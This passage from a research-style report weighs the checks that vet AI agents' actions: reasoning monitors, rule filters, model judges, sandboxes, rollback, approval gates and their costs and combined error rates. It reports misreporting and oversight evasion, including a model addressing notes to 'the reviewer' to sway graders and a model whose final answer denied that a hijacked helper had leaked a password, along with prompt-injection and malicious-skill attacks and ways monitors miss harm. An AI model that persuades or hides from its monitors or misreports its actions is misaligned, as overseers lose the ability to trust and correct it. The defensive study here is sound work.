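Removing an agent's explanations from what a monitor reads can also remove an admission of harm. The after-the-event monitor caught the internal research model only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. The monitor flagged nothing in the user's messages, tool calls and tool results. It would probably have missed this incident without the model's reasoning, though it missed the Mythos 5 incident even with the reasoning included. A monitor that reads reasoning also depends on that reasoning being candid.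 Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, because that could teach them to hide it, but the company disclosed in its August account that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised reasoning.

Even if an inspector sees only the agent's actions, the agent may still be able to persuade it, because an action can contain prose. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its replies and code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The company undid three days of training to remove this behavior. An inspector that never sees the replies would still read the comments, because they are part of the code it has to judge.

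## Cost, delay and actions that cannot be undone

A developer who doesn't trust any single check can run several before every action. But each one adds delay, uses computing power, needs maintenance, and sometimes blocks harmless work. Many systems therefore run a fast check on every action and use slower ones only when the result is inconclusive.

### What each check costs

Fixed rules are the fastest way to vet an agent's actions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines quick automatic checks with a language model as judge. The quick checks took under 10 milliseconds for a whole task, while each call to the judge took 1.2 seconds.

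Model-based checks differ widely. The classifier in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) only answers "allow" or "block". *StepGuard* (2026) and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describe guards that write more than a verdict. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the guard's objections go back to the agent, which then revises its plan.

| Check | Average or typical delay |
|---|---|
| Quick checks in *Agent-Sentry* | Under 0.01 s per task |
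| One-word classifier in *Persona Guardrail* | About 0.02 s per call |
| Guard in *StepGuard* | 0.6 s per call |
| Model judge in *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s per call |
| Guard that gives reasons in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.6 s per step |
| Guard that makes the agent replan in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* | 5.1 s per step |

The hardware and tasks varied, so only the large differences are meaningful. In one comparison on the same hardware, a guard that wrote out its reasons took 1.57 seconds per step, while one that gave only a verdict took 0.15 seconds. The agent itself needed 3.75 seconds per step, so even the slower guard increased the time per step by less than half.

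The number of model calls matters as much as their length. In Joos and Pradel's tests, AgentSentinel consulted a model about eight times as often as AgentBouncer and added 356% to the running time, while AgentBouncer added 79%.

If a fast check takes *t*₁ seconds and passes a share *s* of the cases to a slow check that takes *t*₂ seconds, then

average delay = *t*₁ + *s* × *t*₂

In *Agent-Sentry*, 3.1% of decisions went to the judge, and the average delay per task was 0.073 seconds. Sending every decision to the judge would have raised that delay to 2.4 seconds.

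*SkillsMetric* applies the same idea to agent skills. Its static rules scored 142 skills a second, while a language model reads about one a second. The rules would therefore take about 16 minutes to score the 138,133 public skills in the study, and a model would take 38 hours. The rules flagged 1.75% of the skills, which a model could read in another 40 minutes. Running the rules first and sending only the flagged skills to the model is thus about 40 times faster than using the model alone. The paper puts the saving at about 50-fold, which follows if 2% of skills go to the model and the time the rules take is ignored.

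In a test on skills with known labels, though, the rules caught only 62% of the malicious ones. The model checks only the skills that the rules send to it, so even a perfect model could not have caught the rest. The rules missed all 11 skills that destroyed files with ordinary commands and 7 of the 12 that relied on prompt injection. With a lower threshold, the rules would miss fewer malicious skills but send more skills to the model.

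#### Interruptions and upkeep

After a mistaken block, the agent has to retry or a person has to step in. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in hostile conversations, compared hand-written rules with two versions of a model-based check. In harmless conversations, the two model-based versions wrongly blocked 4.3% and 8.2% of the time, and the rules never did. The rules also blocked far less often overall, 3 times compared with 21 and 51, and someone had to derive them from the policy.

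Requiring approval before every risky action also interrupts users often. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions by how reversible their effects are, then replays recorded agent sessions to count how often a gate would have prompted the user for approval. Over 1,209 harmless sessions, it would have done so 1,904 times, or for more than one in five of the agent's calls. A cruder rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have prompted users 1,895 times, so the finer sorting did not reduce interruptions. It did cover more attacks. Of the 29 that the researchers could trace to a particular action, the finer gate would have prompted the user about all 29 and the cruder one about 18. The whole difference came from treating a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read private data.

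### What a sandbox costs

Starting a sandbox can take longer than any of these checks. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed how long it took to start a sandbox that needed three common Python packages. It took 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download everything first. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox with a package already in memory, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

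A snapshot helps only if it contains what the code needs, which is hard to predict. Agents imported new packages after the first turn in 30.8% of 6,833 sessions. Sivaraman and colleagues calculated that, for one sample of 9,325 requests, snapshots matching each request exactly would need 351 gigabytes and still cover only 90% of them. Their system keeps a smaller set of shared snapshots and loads whatever is missing, which cut startup times by a factor of 3 to 22 compared with existing methods.

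A trial run also needs a way to return to the earlier state. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *DeltaBox* that restoring a saved Docker container takes 1 to 10 seconds, and they measured about 0.4 seconds for E2B, a widely used agent sandbox. Their own system saves only what has changed since the last step, which on coding tasks was about 12% of the memory and a tiny fraction of the files. It restores a sandbox in about 2 milliseconds. Saving one takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent waits for its model to respond.

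Dong and colleagues built DeltaBox for agents that explore many possible solutions, not for vetting. But Caper also has to save and restore a sandbox, and at these speeds that takes almost no time. Most of the time Caper adds would then come from the judging.

### The price of screening first

The marketplace study by Liu and colleagues shows how much static screening can save. If a trial run takes the full 60 seconds, then

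all skills: 98,380 × 60 s ≈ 1,640 machine-hours

flagged skills only: 4,287 × 60 s ≈ 71 machine-hours

The researchers ran each flagged skill three to five times, so both totals could be several times higher, but screening would still save about 96%.

Human review was probably a bigger obstacle than machine time, because it is harder to run in parallel. If the researchers' 64-core server had run 64 containers at once, a one-minute run of every skill would have taken about 26 hours. But two researchers had to review each of the 762 skills that raised an alarm in the sandbox. If 1% of the 94,093 unflagged skills had also raised one, they would have had about 940 more to review.

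To make this saving, the researchers ran only a small random sample of the skills that the text search had passed. They wanted 150 harmless skills for a test set, so they read and ran skills from this group and replaced 12 on which they disagreed. Even if all 12 were harmless, finding no malicious skills among 162 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of almost 2%. That would be about 1,700 malicious skills, more than ten times the number the study confirmed. The real figure may be far lower, but the sample is too small to show it.

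### How the errors of two checks combine

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the false negative rates of two checks, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false positive rates. Let *m*₁₂ be the share of dangerous actions that both miss, and *f*₁₂ the share of harmless actions to which both object. If the system blocks an action only when both checks object, then

false negative rate = *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁₂

false positive rate = *f*₁₂

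If one objection is enough, then

false negative rate = *m*₁₂

false positive rate = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁₂

People often calculate the shared terms by multiplying, with *m*₁₂ = *m*₁ × *m*₂ and *f*₁₂ = *f*₁ × *f*₂. This is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the second check is no more likely to misjudge an action the first misjudged than any other action. Without that assumption, the separate rates give only a range, as Ray notes for gates that block when any judge objects. The table shows the products and the ranges for a first check with *m*₁ = 20% and *f*₁ = 2%, and a second with *m*₂ = 10% and *f*₂ = 5%.

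| | Both must object | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed, if independent | 28% | 2% |
| Dangerous actions missed, possible range | 20–30% | 0–10% |
| Harmless actions blocked, if independent | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Harmless actions blocked, possible range | 0–2% | 5–7% |

It is therefore risky to rely on the multiplied figure of 2%. If every harmful action that gets past the better check also gets past the weaker one, the pair still misses 10%, and adding the weaker check only blocks more harmless actions by mistake.

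Staged screening blocks a skill only if both stages flag it, because the second stage checks only the skills that the first has flagged as suspicious. Auto mode's two stages work the same way, so adding the second reduced mistaken blocks but let more dangerous actions through.

In Anthropic's August study, paid testers and auto mode judged the same planted commands, which allows a rough test of whether their errors are independent. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands. If the errors were independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused 6. Some commands probably look harmless to both humans and machines.

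Checks that use different evidence may share fewer errors. In *SkillsMetric*, static rules detected 93% of attacks hidden inside other data, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 56% of them as it ran the skills. For attacks in compiled programs, the rules detected 42% and Claude recognised 84%. This preliminary comparison suggests pairing a pattern scanner with a model instead of asking two models to read the same text.

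Independence matters over a long session too. If a check misses each dangerous action with probability β, the chance that at least one of *H* dangerous actions gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^*H*

If a check misses each harmful action with probability β = 5%, and the misses are independent, a session with *H* = 20 harmful actions has a 64% chance of at least one miss. If a misleading instruction early in the session makes the check miss either all 20 actions or none, the chance is only 5%, but all 20 get through when it happens. If no session ever contains more than one miss, the chance is 100%. The average number of misses per session is one in all three cases.

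### Actions that a trial run serves poorly

In the planning research that *POLAR* (2026) builds on, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions can restore the original state. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for this in practice: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A backup can satisfy the first two conditions but not the third, so it can't undo a disclosure.

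Sending an email fails the third condition. A trial in a sandbox with network access sends the email. Without network access, the trial shows the recipient and the message, but these are already visible in the text of a direct call to an email tool. A trial is more useful when a script composes the message, because reading the script may not be enough to tell what it will send.

Payments pose a further problem because the trial can't include the real bank. A simulated bank's reply doesn't show whether the real one would accept the payment, and if the trial does reach the real bank, running the command again may pay twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studies such duplicates. One of its rules is that agents shouldn't treat a timeout as a failure, because the action may already have taken effect. Some services let the sender attach a key to a request so that the service can ignore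 repeats, but only one of the four social platforms in the study honours it. On another, a new post can take three minutes to appear, so an agent that checks immediately may conclude that it needs to post again.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes handling reversible and irreversible actions separately. The system buffers changes it can reverse, then commits or discards them. Emails, public posts and blockchain payments go through an approval process instead. *Parallax* (2026) likewise accepts that rollback works only inside the system's own environment, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside it.

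Someone still has to judge how easily each action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools and put 115 in their least reversible class, more than half of the 203 that change anything. These are draft ratings. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, half matched the draft and nearly all the others moved to a less reversible class.

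Even a file edit can become harder to reverse with time. If an agent makes a bad edit to a document and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the old copy removes both the mistake and the colleague's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, merging the versions preserved both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping changes.

### Between the check and the action

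A check can be correct when it finishes but out of date by the time the action runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. For example, an agent might read a configuration file and find it harmless, but somebody might replace the file before the agent loads it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 ordinary agent tasks by hand and found that 56 relied on something that could change between two steps. This figure counts openings for attack rather than successful attacks. Merging the two steps into a single tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Their automatic monitor found only 14% of the cases in the plans that the agent actually made. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) found only two papers on the problem, *Mind the Gap* and one that reported it in ten open-source browser agents,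 where a web page can change after the agent has planned its next click.

A trial run on a copy makes the gap longer, because the real run has to wait for the trial and the verdict. With a sixty-second trial, the gap is at least 35 times as long as the one Lilienthal and Hong measured, and waiting for a person's approval could extend it to hours. The gatekeeper can compare the files again just before the real run and repeat the trial if they differ. Caper avoids the problem for files by keeping the container in which the approved command ran. Neither solution covers a bank balance or a web page, which can change at any time.

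#### Inspecting too late

An agent that inspects a program for itself may also run it before the inspection is finished. Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Harm*, gave 12 models office tasks in finance, law and consulting. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to run a helper program that an attacker had secretly replaced. These attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. In three of them, the agent did inspect the program or try to:

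- Claude Opus 5 sent two commands in the same message, one to run a compiled helper and one to take it apart. The second revealed the attack, but the helper had already downloaded and run a script from the internet.
- Claude Sonnet 5 ran a helper, read its source code later and announced that it would not follow the hidden instructions. By then the helper had forwarded an email containing a one-time password. The model's final answer denied that this had happened.
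- GPT-6 Astra tried to read a compiled helper as text, got an error message and ran the helper anyway.

Yang and colleagues conclude that an inspection is protective "only if its result can gate execution". A harness can enforce this by holding each call until the inspection returns a verdict, and by continuing to hold it if the inspection itself fails. When the agent does its own inspecting, nothing forces it to wait for the result before making the call.

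The attacks worked better when the agent couldn't simply read the program. Attacks that supplied a general-purpose helper succeeded against Kimi K3 in 40% of runs when the helper was in readable Python and in 80% to 100% when it was compiled. Each percentage comes from five runs, but readable Python had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, with every model tested this way. Claude Opus 5 was a partial exception, because an unfamiliar compiled program prompted it to check more thoroughly.

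### Which check should come first

For reversible actions, such as edits and commands inside a project, the evidence supports applying fixed rules first and then running the action in a way that the system can roll back. Caper let through less harm than the systems that judged commands without running them, and fast snapshots have removed much of the overhead. The decision to keep or undo the changes has to come before anybody builds on them.

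Irreversible actions have to be read before they run, because a mistake may be impossible to correct. Rules can check the recipient and the amount, a classifier can check whether the user asked for the action, and a person can decide the few cases with the most at stake. A person shouldn't be the only safeguard, since the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Limits on spending and recipients reduce the damage from any harmful action that passes all these checks.

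Opaque programs should run in a sandbox without real passwords before they get any real access. A static scan is worth running first because it can reject some of them in milliseconds, but programs that pass should still go through the sandbox trial. Passing the trial doesn't show that a program is safe, so its access should stay limited when it runs for real. This ordering is an inference from separate studies, which tested individual checks or particular combinations but didn't compare these three sequences with their alternatives.

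People who favour inspection could accept most of this and still want a model to read reversible commands before they run, because neither a rollback nor a record of effects shows what the user wanted. Supporters of trial runs would object to using a text search to choose which skills to run, and would use the extra machine-hours to run the 94,093 untested skills as well.

People who favour containment would object to sorting actions by whether they can be undone, because that judgement can also be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi compared their ratings with the labels that tool makers supply, and the two disagreed for 118 of 481 tools. At the level where their gate starts to require approval, the makers' labels would have let through 20 tools that the ratings would have stopped. On this view, an agent should have only the access that its task needs, however its tools are labelled.
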